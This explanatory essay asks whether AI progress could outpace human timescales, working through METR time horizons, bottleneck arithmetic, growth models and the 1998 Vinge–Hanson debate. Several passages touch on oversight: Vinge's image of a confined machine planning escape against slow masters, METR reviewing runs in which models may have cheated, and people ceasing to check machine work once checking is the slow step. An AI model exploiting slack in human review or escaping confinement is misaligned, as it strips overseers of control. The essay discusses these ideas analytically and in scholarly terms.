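# Whether technological change could outpace human timescales, and why a capable machine might be held to human speed

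## What would it mean for technology to outpace human timescales?

Technology outpaces human timescales when it acts or changes faster than people can notice what is happening, decide how to respond, learn new ways of working and reorganise around them. Those timescales vary widely. A person reacts to a light in about a quarter of a second, while an industry can take decades to rebuild itself around a new kind of machine, so the same technology may be much too fast for people in one respect and delayed by them in another. Most of the current argument concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking many steps on their own, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

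### Three speeds

People who discuss the subject often confuse how fast a machine acts, how fast research advances and how fast society takes up the results. The supermarket barcode shows why it helps to separate them. The invention, which Norman Woodland and Bernard Silver patented in the United States in 1952, was hardly used for two decades, partly because cheap lasers and small computers did not yet exist. Deployment, which means putting a technology to use, came in 1974, when a cashier in Troy, Ohio, scanned a packet of chewing gum. Diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work needed to use it well, took years more. Manufacturers had to print codes on their packets, and shops had to buy new tills and then learn to reorder stock from the sales records.

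The scanner in Troy read a code in a fraction of a second from its first day. A scanner ten times as fast would not have led the next shop to adopt one any sooner.

### How fast machines act

A recent case from mathematics illustrates the first speed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water and air flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether they can ever break down and give an infinite speed. The question had been open for some ninety years, since Jean Leray's work in 1934, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. In September 2026 OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on it. After about 88 hours they had proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. Another AI model then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof so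 that Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, could verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports.

Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it, and throughput is the amount of finished work a process delivers per unit of time. Running 10,000 agents side by side increases throughput. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, OpenAI fit a century of continuous machine work into less than four days. Extra copies do less to reduce latency. A thousand workers can finish a thousand separate one-hour problems in an hour, but when debugging a complicated program, each repair exposes the next fault, so the job goes faster only if each step does.

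The agents also exchanged 2.7 million messages. A person who read one every ten seconds, for 2,000 working hours a year, would need nearly four years to read them all. Nobody had to, because Lean could check the finished proof, but few kinds of work have such a checker.

Comparing 88 hours with ninety years makes the machines look better than they should, because the 88 hours followed a good deal of slow human work. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the forcing approach. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already used it on a simpler set of equations, and OpenAI started on 1 September after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster has also asked whether drafts typed into OpenAI's coding tool gave its models a head start. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised usage data helped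 improve its models.

What followed the proof was also slow. Engineers had already used these equations to design wings for a century without it, and it doesn't change how water flows through a pipe. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, waits two years after publication before it considers an award.

### How fast research advances

The second speed is harder to measure. The best-known attempt comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each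 task. Then it fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*. In simplified form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half.

A time horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can manage, though many readers mistakenly take the name to mean how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps.

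Horizons have lengthened quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes (error range 117 to 480) for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a looser figure of about a working week.

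The doubling time has shortened as well. METR put it at about seven months when it introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It then estimated 131 days in January, for the period since 2023, and about 3.6 months in November. Part of the January change came from a new choice of tasks, so the apparent acceleration is somewhat uncertain. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year.

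How far this carries over to ordinary work is in dispute. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its human testers start without context, as a new hire would. Results are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone inside the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That would put the 50% mark at a few hours at most, far short of 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is widening. But the OpenAI figure had doubled from 23%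 in March, so performance on real work is also rising fast.

Faster research could in turn produce faster machines. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks looking for signs of this at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can do little to check this estimate. The researchers disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

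### Human times beside machine times

The human figures below are rough orders of magnitude, and the projections assume that METR's November doubling time holds, which it may not.

| Human step | Usual length | What machines do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to a signal | About a quarter of a second | An automated trading system can send thousands of orders |
| Reviewing a substantial piece of work | Hours to several days | OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in under four days |
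| One budget cycle | A year | Time horizons grow about tenfold |
| Retraining for a new occupation | One to four years | Time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years |
| A generation | 25 to 30 years | METR's whole record of time horizons, which starts in 2019, covers about seven |

METR's evaluations depend on both machine speed and human speed. To estimate a model's horizon, METR launches about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people must look through the runs in which the model may have cheated.

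### Waiting and throttling

The delay in that example is unintended. The machine has finished, but its results wait for people who are busy, and METR is trying to speed the process up. Throttling, by contrast, means deliberately running a machine, or letting it act, more slowly than it could. An electric bicycle stuck in traffic and one whose motor cuts out at a legal speed limit may cover the same distance in an hour, but clearing the road would speed up only the first. The difference matters for any forecast because people put money and ingenuity into removing delays that nobody wants, while a deliberate limit lasts as long as somebody is willing to defend it.

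A company may keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's action before it takes effect, because nobody has redesigned the work yet or because it wants a person to have time to think. The two cases look identical from outside. The difference shows when the queue grows and a manager has to decide whether the delay is a nuisance or the purpose of the step.

### The two rival claims

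One side holds that people limit the pace of technological change because they control deployment. However fast a machine produces designs or programs, somebody must decide to use them, and must usually test them, pay for them and train staff first. If each of those steps is necessary, the slowest one limits the overall pace, and that step is generally done by people. Some people already defended this position in a 1998 debate over whether machines would bring runaway change. It also gets some support from inside the AI industry. By October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and the company still described humans as central to its research.

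The other side holds that machines will outrun supervision. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the classic statement in an essay on what he called the Singularity. Vinge (1993) argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, and that people got ahead of them by trying things out in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that run these trials even faster would, he argued, leave people behind in the same way. Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined, and asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, the prisoner has a year to plan for every half-minute that passes for the guards. Present agents are only several times faster than people, and Vinge considered speed the lesser worry, since a dog's mind running very fast would still be a dog's mind. But machines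 could outrun supervision without being a million times faster, because people may stop checking a machine's work once checking is what slows everything down.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom touched on the disagreement in *Superintelligence* (2014), when he asked whether better organisation alone could give humanity superhuman intelligence. He thought it could, but only slowly, because organisations run by humans are "confined to work on human timescales". Readers objected that organisations consist of people and equipment, and asked whether anyone would say that securities trade at human timescales. The objection is good, but it narrows Bostrom's claim more than it refutes it, because human speed limits only the steps that a person has to carry out. Trading firms no longer need a person to place each order, so they trade, and make costly mistakes, at machine speed. They still hire, budget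 and argue with regulators about as slowly as other organisations do.

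## Why can one slow step hold back a fast machine?

The claim that people set the pace of technological change rests on arithmetic that factory managers have used for decades. For example, a workshop might make chairs at three stations. The saw can cut parts for 60 chairs an hour, the assemblers can put together 20, and the paint booth can finish 40. The workshop makes only 20 chairs an hour, because every chair has to pass through assembly. Assembly is the bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole process.

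Suppose the owner buys a saw that is twice as fast. The workshop still makes 20 chairs an hour, so throughput hasn't changed. But cut parts now pile up in front of the assemblers at 100 sets an hour instead of 40, or 800 sets in an eight-hour day instead of 320. If the assemblers take the oldest parts first, a set cut at the end of the first day waits 40 working hours instead of 16, so latency is worse.

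Spending money on assembly raises output at once, but only up to a point. If the assemblers speed up to 30 chairs an hour, the workshop makes 30. If they speed up to 50, the workshop makes only 40, because the paint booth has become the bottleneck.

### The theory of constraints

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who sold scheduling software to factories, built a management theory on this observation and set it out in a 1984 novel, *The Goal*. His theory of constraints holds that one step, or at most a few, limits any process at a given moment. He advised managers to find that step, get as much out of it as they can, and adjust the other steps to suit it before paying for more capacity there. They should then look again, because the bottleneck may have moved.

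In the novel, a troop of boys on a hike can travel no faster than the slowest boy, who is also carrying a heavy pack. The leader shares out the load and puts him at the front. The faster boys, who had been racing ahead and then waiting, now walk at his pace. This is a form of throttling, but it doesn't delay the troop, because racing ahead didn't get everyone home any sooner.

*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Goldratt, 2006) recounts how car makers worked out the same rule in practice. Henry Ford limited the space for parts between stations, so the workers feeding it had to stop when it filled up. By 1926 his company could turn iron ore into a finished car in 81 hours. Toyota made too many kinds of part for Ford's method, so it attached a card to each container. A station got the card back when the next station took the container away, and without a card it could not make more. Both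 companies left people and equipment idle on purpose and achieved very high output per worker. So even apart from safety, there is a reason to hold back a fast machine when the next step cannot yet use what it makes.

### Amdahl's law

A production line works on many chairs at once, so its output depends only on its slowest station. But when a single job goes through several steps in turn, time saved at any step shortens the whole job.

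Let the job take one unit of time at first. A machine speeds up a share *p* of it by a factor *s*. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, while the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and dividing the old time by the new gives the speed-up, *S*:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a report takes ten days, three of them spent drafting. If a machine makes the drafting instant, the report still takes seven days, so the job goes 1.43 times as fast. Now suppose a machine does nine of the ten days' work 100 times faster, and a person does the rest at the usual speed. The machine's share shrinks to 0.09 days, but the person's share still takes a full day, which is now 92% of the total time. The whole job goes about 9.2 times as fast. An infinitely fast machine would raise that only to 10, while keeping the same machine and halving the person's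 day would raise it to about 17.

The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, who made the argument in words to defend single powerful processors against machines that link many. Amdahl (1967) estimated that 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, which had to happen in sequence. He thought engineers might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor, however many processors it had.

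Two decades later, a team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three physics programs on 1,024 processors. Sequential steps took 0.4% to 0.8% of the running time. Amdahl's formula would limit the speed-up for those shares to between 125 and 250 times, but *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times. These results don't contradict the formula, because the team gave the larger machine a larger problem, as scientists usually do, and the sequential steps hardly grew with it.

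Someone who wants the same ten-day report sooner can get it about 9 times faster. Someone willing to wait the full ten days can keep one day of human work, run the machine for the other nine, and get about 90 times as much work done. But this larger gain is possible only if one day of human work is still enough, which may be true for setting up a far more detailed simulation but not for reading ninety reports.

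### Queues

When the human step does have to grow with the work, its capacity matters, and delays become serious well before people reach their limit. Consider a reviewer who can properly check ten items a day on average. That figure is the reviewer's verification capacity. Items arrive at random, and some take longer to check than others. Under the standard simple model of such a queue, the average time from an item's arrival to its completion, in days, is

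1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates counted in items per day.

| Arrivals a day | Average time until an item is finished | Average number of items on the desk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | One day | 9 |
| 9.9 | Ten days | 99 |
| 20 | Keeps lengthening | Grows by 10 every day |

Items can wait a long time even when the reviewer can handle more than arrives, because time left unused on a quiet morning can't be saved for a busy afternoon. At eight arrivals a day, the reviewer has room for two more, so a backlog from a busy day clears soon afterwards. At 9.9 arrivals, the reviewer has room for only a tenth of an item more, and the same backlog takes weeks to clear. A machine that raises arrivals from 8 to 9.9 a day therefore increases finished work by 24% but makes the average item take twenty times as long to get through review.

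Steadier arrivals shorten the queue at 9.9 items a day, and if items came at perfectly even intervals and each took exactly the same time to check, there would be no queue. At 20 a day, the queue grows however steady the arrivals are, because the reviewer still finishes ten a day, the same number as if the machine were half as fast. After 50 working days, 500 items are waiting, and a new one has 50 working days of checking ahead of it. In practice, somebody intervenes long before that by hiring, turning work away, or letting the reviewer skim.

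### Weak links in an economy

Economists have a version of the argument for whole economies, in which the slow step is an input that nothing else can easily replace. Call the amount of machine work *X* and the amount of human work *Z*, and let output be

*Y* = 2*XZ* / (*X* + *Z*)

With one unit each of machine and human work, output is 1. Ten units of machine work raise it to 1.82, and a hundred raise it to 1.98. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *X* gives 2*Z* / (1 + *Z*/*X*), which shows why output never reaches 2. As *X* grows, *Z*/*X* approaches zero and output approaches 2*Z*, a limit that only more or better human work can raise.

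This is Amdahl's law in another form. If we take the reciprocal of the formula, 1/*Y* is the average of 1/*X* and 1/*Z*, so the two inputs behave like consecutive steps that each take time.

The height of the ceiling depends on how well the inputs can replace one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is one half in the formula above. When σ is below 1, every input is essential, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known account of the case where σ is below 1 in 1993. He was partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed because a rubber seal had turned brittle, although the rest of the craft was sound.

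Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the idea for the American economy. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some fixed set of tasks that now make up a share *m* of the economy's costs. Output would rise by the factor

(1 / (1 − *m*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the economy, so if σ is 0.5, free and unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer. Tasks that people do by thinking at a computer make up perhaps a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in those tasks would raise output by about 19% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, by 50% if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about the value of σ, which nobody can observe directly.

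Their best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace everything else, firms would have spent a growing share on them as they got cheaper. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point with a desktop machine, which has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times more productive, partly because a person still has to decide what to calculate. Electricity, engines and computers did not lift American growth for long either. Income per person has risen by about 2% a year on average since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

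This evidence comes from machines that could take over only some kinds of task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, different tasks, such as designing a house and wiring it, are poor substitutes for each other, but within a single task, a good enough machine replaces a person completely. The ceiling therefore depends on which tasks machines cannot do, and we cannot infer from a low σ in the past how many such tasks will remain.

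As long as the list is not empty, it takes up a growing share of what people spend. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Four musicians take as long to play a Haydn quartet as they did in Haydn's day, while a factory worker produces many times more than before. Since musicians could take other jobs, their pay has to rise roughly in step with factory pay, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The formula for *Y* gives the same result. If each input earns what it adds to output, human work earns half of all income when *X* and *Z* are equal, and 99% when there is a hundred times as much machine work as human work.

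Jones and Tonetti consider the limiting case in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%, such as running a kindergarten class or sitting with a confused dementia patient through the night. Output would rise by a factor of about 3.6 at their preferred elasticity of substitution (σ). After that, the economy would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%.

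### The novelty bottleneck

Among the things a person may still have to do is explain what is wanted. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a model in which this effort keeps growing with the size of the task. A task consists of *E* separate decisions. An AI agent can guess what its user would want for most of them, but a share ν (the Greek letter nu) are novel, so the user must spell them out. The user must also check the output, correct errors and divide the work into pieces the agent can manage. If each of these costs a fixed amount per decision, human effort *H* is

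*H* = (ν + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) × *E*

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing. Suppose the bracket comes to 0.2. A task of 1,000 decisions then takes 200 units of human effort, and one of 10,000 takes 2,000. A better agent might cut the bracket to 0.02, which would be an enormous gain, but twice the task would still mean twice the effort.

The idea is more plausible than it may look, because people often don't know what they want until they see something they dislike. Liang imagines a user who gives an agent $10,000 to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. If the agent proposes an app that is legally dubious or will collapse after six months, the user discovers a preference missing from instructions that had seemed complete. Larger projects create more chances for this to happen.

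Still, Liang concedes that the proportional growth is an assumption, and the simulations in the paper only work through its consequences. It could fail in several ways. One general instruction might settle thousands of smaller decisions. An agent that learned its user's wishes during a task would need less guidance as it went on. And where a machine can check the result against a complete goal, human effort may hardly grow. The statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, fits on a few pages, and it would have been no longer if OpenAI had used a million agents instead of 10,000.

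Liang's treatment of errors also allows for less human checking than the commentary on it suggests. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and at 95% it almost never does. For each unchecked stretch of work to be right at least 80% of the time, a person must check every 4 steps at 95% reliability, every 22 at 99%, and every 223 at 99.9%. Liang argues that checking will remain a burden because each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes engineers about as much effort as the one before. But on these figures each extra nine also cuts the number of checks about tenfold, so human effort could become very small even if it stayed proportional to the task.

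Liang's model leaves out agents that set their own goals and so would not need anyone to tell them what is wanted. People who worry about supervision have these agents most in mind.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A formula with a fixed slow step gives a ceiling only while that step stays the same, and people are quite good at changing steps that become expensive. The simplest remedy is to add capacity at the slow step. If a second reviewer joins the one who faces 9.9 arrivals a day, and both draw from the same pile, the average time to finish an item falls from ten working days to about one working hour, assuming an eight-hour day. Toyota added capacity without adding machines. Changing the dies in its presses took two to three hours in the 1940s, and manufacturers generally made large batches so that they could change dies less often. Toyota's production chief, Taiichi Ohno, did not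 accept the changeover time as fixed, and by the 1960s the company had cut it to three minutes.

People can also split a slow step so that only part of the work needs the scarce person. Suppose a quick screening test can safely settle 60% of the items that would otherwise go to a reviewer. The reviewer then receives eight items a day instead of twenty, and an unmanageable queue becomes a half-day wait. Hospitals do something similar when a nurse sorts patients before a doctor sees them. The screening has to be reliable, because a poor test lets through the items that most needed a person.

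Removing one bottleneck often uncovers another, which may be harder to deal with. Goldratt's *My Saga to Improve Production* (1996) describes factories that improved dramatically after following his advice. The bottleneck then moved outside the factory, sometimes to a mistaken company policy that production engineers couldn't fix. Output stalled, the improved departments had more workers than they needed, and managers laid off the extra workers in the next downturn. Some of the plants closed. Goldratt spent years on a method for finding bad policies.

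The steps that people still carry out are, on the whole, the ones that have resisted automation longest, and this selection effect supports the view that human steps will last. Amdahl made a similar point about processors. He conceded that engineers had overcome every earlier obstacle to making them faster, but said of the remaining ones, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." Even so, his case is a warning against relying on such a limit. His formula was right, but scientists found larger problems to apply it to, and machines with very many processors became the normal way to do large-scale computing.

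The evidence from economic history is similarly mixed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but used them only for the tasks machines already did then, at least 87% of the growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) since that year would not have happened. On this account, growth came mainly from relieving one bottleneck after another, and hardly at all from speeding up steps that were already fast. The estimate is shaky, however, because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the advantage they find for machines over people almost disappears.

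Their forecasts depend heavily on whether the last human tasks are automated. If AI continues the historical pattern, American growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the equations becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and growth of 30% or more by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that in another 2026 model, by Davidson and colleagues, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. A bottleneck has the same effect in all these models, but they differ on how long each bottleneck lasts, and the arithmetic cannot settle that.

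A process with a slow step can also be replaced by one that never had that step. Photographers once sent film away and waited days for prints. In the 1980s, shops with compact developing machines cut the wait to an hour. That was close to the limit, because customers still had to drop off their film and come back. Digital cameras avoided that limit because they had no film to develop. Similarly, knowing how slowly a firm with human reviewers must move is little help in predicting the speed of a competitor that has dropped them. The competitor may make more mistakes, but they will slow it down only if they harm the competitor itself and not just others.

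People who want to do damage need the slow steps least. A bank installing new software must test it and train its staff, but a thief using AI to find a security flaw in the bank's existing software has to do neither. Jones concludes from cases like this that when a process depends on every link, improving one does little good until the others catch up, but damaging one can stop the whole process. Weak links may therefore delay the benefits of AI and bring forward some of its harms.

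## Why would people's control of deployment set the pace?

A thief can use a new technology without asking anyone, but a hospital or a bank usually cannot. The argument that people set the pace of change begins with users like the hospital. It has four premises:

1. A technology changes the world only when somebody deploys it.
2. Deployment needs decisions by people and organisations, who usually have to change how they work as well.
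3. Those decisions and changes take time, and a faster machine does not shorten it.
4. People will not hand the decisions over to machines.

If all four are true, the people who deploy a machine are the bottleneck, and making the machine a thousand times faster would hardly change the world any sooner.

A technology has to be used before it changes much. A drug cures nobody until patients take it, for example. But an inventor can also be a user. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without any customer's consent, and apply the results directly to the next model.

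The claim that deployment needs human decisions is nearly as secure, but it matters who makes them. A hospital that wants software to read its scans must satisfy its doctors, insurers and often a regulator, and any of them can delay the project. A company that releases a chatbot decides alone, and schools find out afterwards that pupils are using it for homework. People control the timing in both cases, but the teachers who have to adapt to the chatbot had no say in when it was released.

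Whether machines can shorten the deciding and reorganising depends on the work. A committee that meets once a month won't meet sooner just because a machine wrote the report in seconds. But a machine can also draft the contract, run the tests and help train the staff, and those jobs may account for much of the wait.

The argument's weakest premise is that people will keep making deployment decisions themselves. If those decisions are the slow step, a firm that automates them may gain an advantage over its rivals, and the rest of the argument gives no reason to think firms won't try.

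### The 1998 debate

In a 1993 essay, Vinge expected that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent ones, on ever shorter time scales. Because they could try things out in very fast simulations, he thought the human era might end within a month or two of their arrival, or even a day or two, which would leave committees almost no time to act. He gave little weight to people's power to refuse the technology, arguing that a government that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

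Vinge accepted that people absorb technology slowly. He thought that without superhuman minds, fast invention would give people "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". But he denied that a superhuman machine would have to wait for people.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). An open debate followed on an email list from 6 to 20 September.

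Max More, a philosopher who co-founded the futurist Extropy Institute, was sure that machines would reach human-level intelligence but doubted that everything would change within weeks of their surpassing it. He thought that idea came more easily to computer scientists than to economists. More argued that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to alter the world, and would have to carry out experiments and wait for the results. He therefore predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which the superintelligence would work mostly at the pace of the slower organisations around it and the economy would speed up only gradually.

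Suppose a superintelligence designs a better battery in an afternoon. It still has to persuade a bank to finance a factory, a town to approve the factory, and a car maker to trust cells that haven't been tested through a winter. More gave the example of office computers, which businesses had used for decades. He wrote that productivity gains had begun to appear only in the previous few years, as companies redesigned their procedures.

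More thought that one superintelligence, or a few, would not speed up the economy much. He granted that millions of very fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, though not a sudden break. That qualification matters more now. Developers can run thousands of copies of a program at once, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the case of many fast minds looks more likely than the case of a few.

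He also assumed that the slower organisations would stay dominant. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar assumption when he wrote that anyone who raced ahead would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge replied that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and little need for the people left behind. In that case nobody would have to approve the battery factory, though building it would still take time.

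Vinge also argued that new technologies would be so much better, and so easy to install, that owners would be forced to adopt them even after investing enormous sums in the old ones. The owners would still make the decision, but a firm that loses money every month it waits has little control over the timing. Vinge himself hoped for a slow transition, which he wrote would be far safer.

The email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) came closest to the present dispute. Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, suggested that laboratories would produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. The result might be "social shear", in which some people push forward as fast as they can, some hang back, and others try to hold society together. In engineering, shear is the strain in a material when neighbouring layers slide in different directions or at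 different speeds, and in rock it can build up until it causes an earthquake.

Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than people could carry out, and that for growth, "the rate at which changes can be absorbed has long been a limiting factor."

That is a strong answer if the claim is about the average pace. If a hospital can take on two big changes a year, 500 proposals will help it little more than 50 would, although the best two of 500 are likely to be better than the best two of 50. But Finney worried about the distance between people, which an average doesn't show. If one firm can take on twenty changes a year and its neighbour only two, faster invention may widen the gap between them even if the average barely moves.

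Hanson estimated that if progress followed the world's total computing power, it might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. But an economy that doubled every two years would grow by about 41% a year, compared with the roughly 2% Americans are used to. So a person can reject Vinge's timescale of months and days and still expect change much faster than any society has ever had to absorb.

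### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the argument its best-known modern form in a 2025 essay. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, even if it keeps improving, because they think something limits the speed of every stage between a laboratory result and a changed economy. The table follows the stages Narayanan set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay.

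| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same approach |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much it helps users | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses need safety checks |
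| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A capable model can be far from a useful product. AI can pass the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, but as Narayanan points out, lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. A tool that occasionally invents a court case may be worse than no tool, even if it scores well on the exam.

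Slow adoption can also delay invention. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Engineers needed cars to encounter odd situations on real roads before they could teach them to handle those situations, but nobody wanted thousands of unready cars on the road. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces forecasts of slow progress to a similar assumption, that developers can't build AI with fully general abilities in the lab alone. This assumption is most plausible for work like driving or nursing, and least plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can test many of the answers without deployment.

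Narayanan's most striking example is radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outdo them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and according to Narayanan this does not seem to be because radiologists still beat AI at any known ability. This is good evidence that a capable machine does not automatically displace people, but weaker evidence that people are slow to adopt one, because radiologists may also do useful things that nobody has thought to test.

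In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it. In their view, this gives people many chances to shape the result, so they need not worry so much about how fast the models improve. Many of the limits on AI are outside the machine, in law, organisations and the physical world, so an AI system cannot escape them by improving its own design.

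They add that many of these limits *should* be outside the machine, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. But the forecast of slow change needs evidence that people will keep control of deployment, and a good reason for them to keep it is not evidence that they will.

The best-known opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves until they far surpass people. One of its authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote a long reply to the essay and was surprised that it barely discussed self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that no improvement in design would remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems, and that they thought AI researchers were nowhere near such self-improvement. METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic makes that second claim look much less certain than it did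 in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives.

Some readers warmed to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor told those readers that they had misunderstood it, because a poor model was no evidence for the thesis and a breakthrough the next day would be no evidence against it. Their position is consistent, since the thesis concerns what happens after invention, but it means that AI's record in mathematics, however impressive, cannot settle the argument. A sharp rise in output per worker across many industries would be much better evidence against the thesis.

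Other critics accept the slow start but doubt that it tells us much about what comes later. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens writes that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not show AI is continuous with earlier inventions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting a gradual path to systems that could substitute for people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. People could still earn a living with their brains after engines replaced muscles, and the post asks what would be left for them once machines took over that work too.

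People have less reason to keep control of decisions if machines decide better. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that there was no particular reason for evolution to have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, so people who use AI will get better as well. They may be right about forecasts, but a manager who acts on an AI system's forecast has already handed over part of the decision.

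### Cowen's slow sectors

Tyler Cowen (2025), an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar conclusion in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, but he starts from Baumol's cost disease. The disease has already filled much of the American economy with slow, inefficient industries that the government runs or subsidises, and Cowen does not expect them to adopt AI quickly or use it well.

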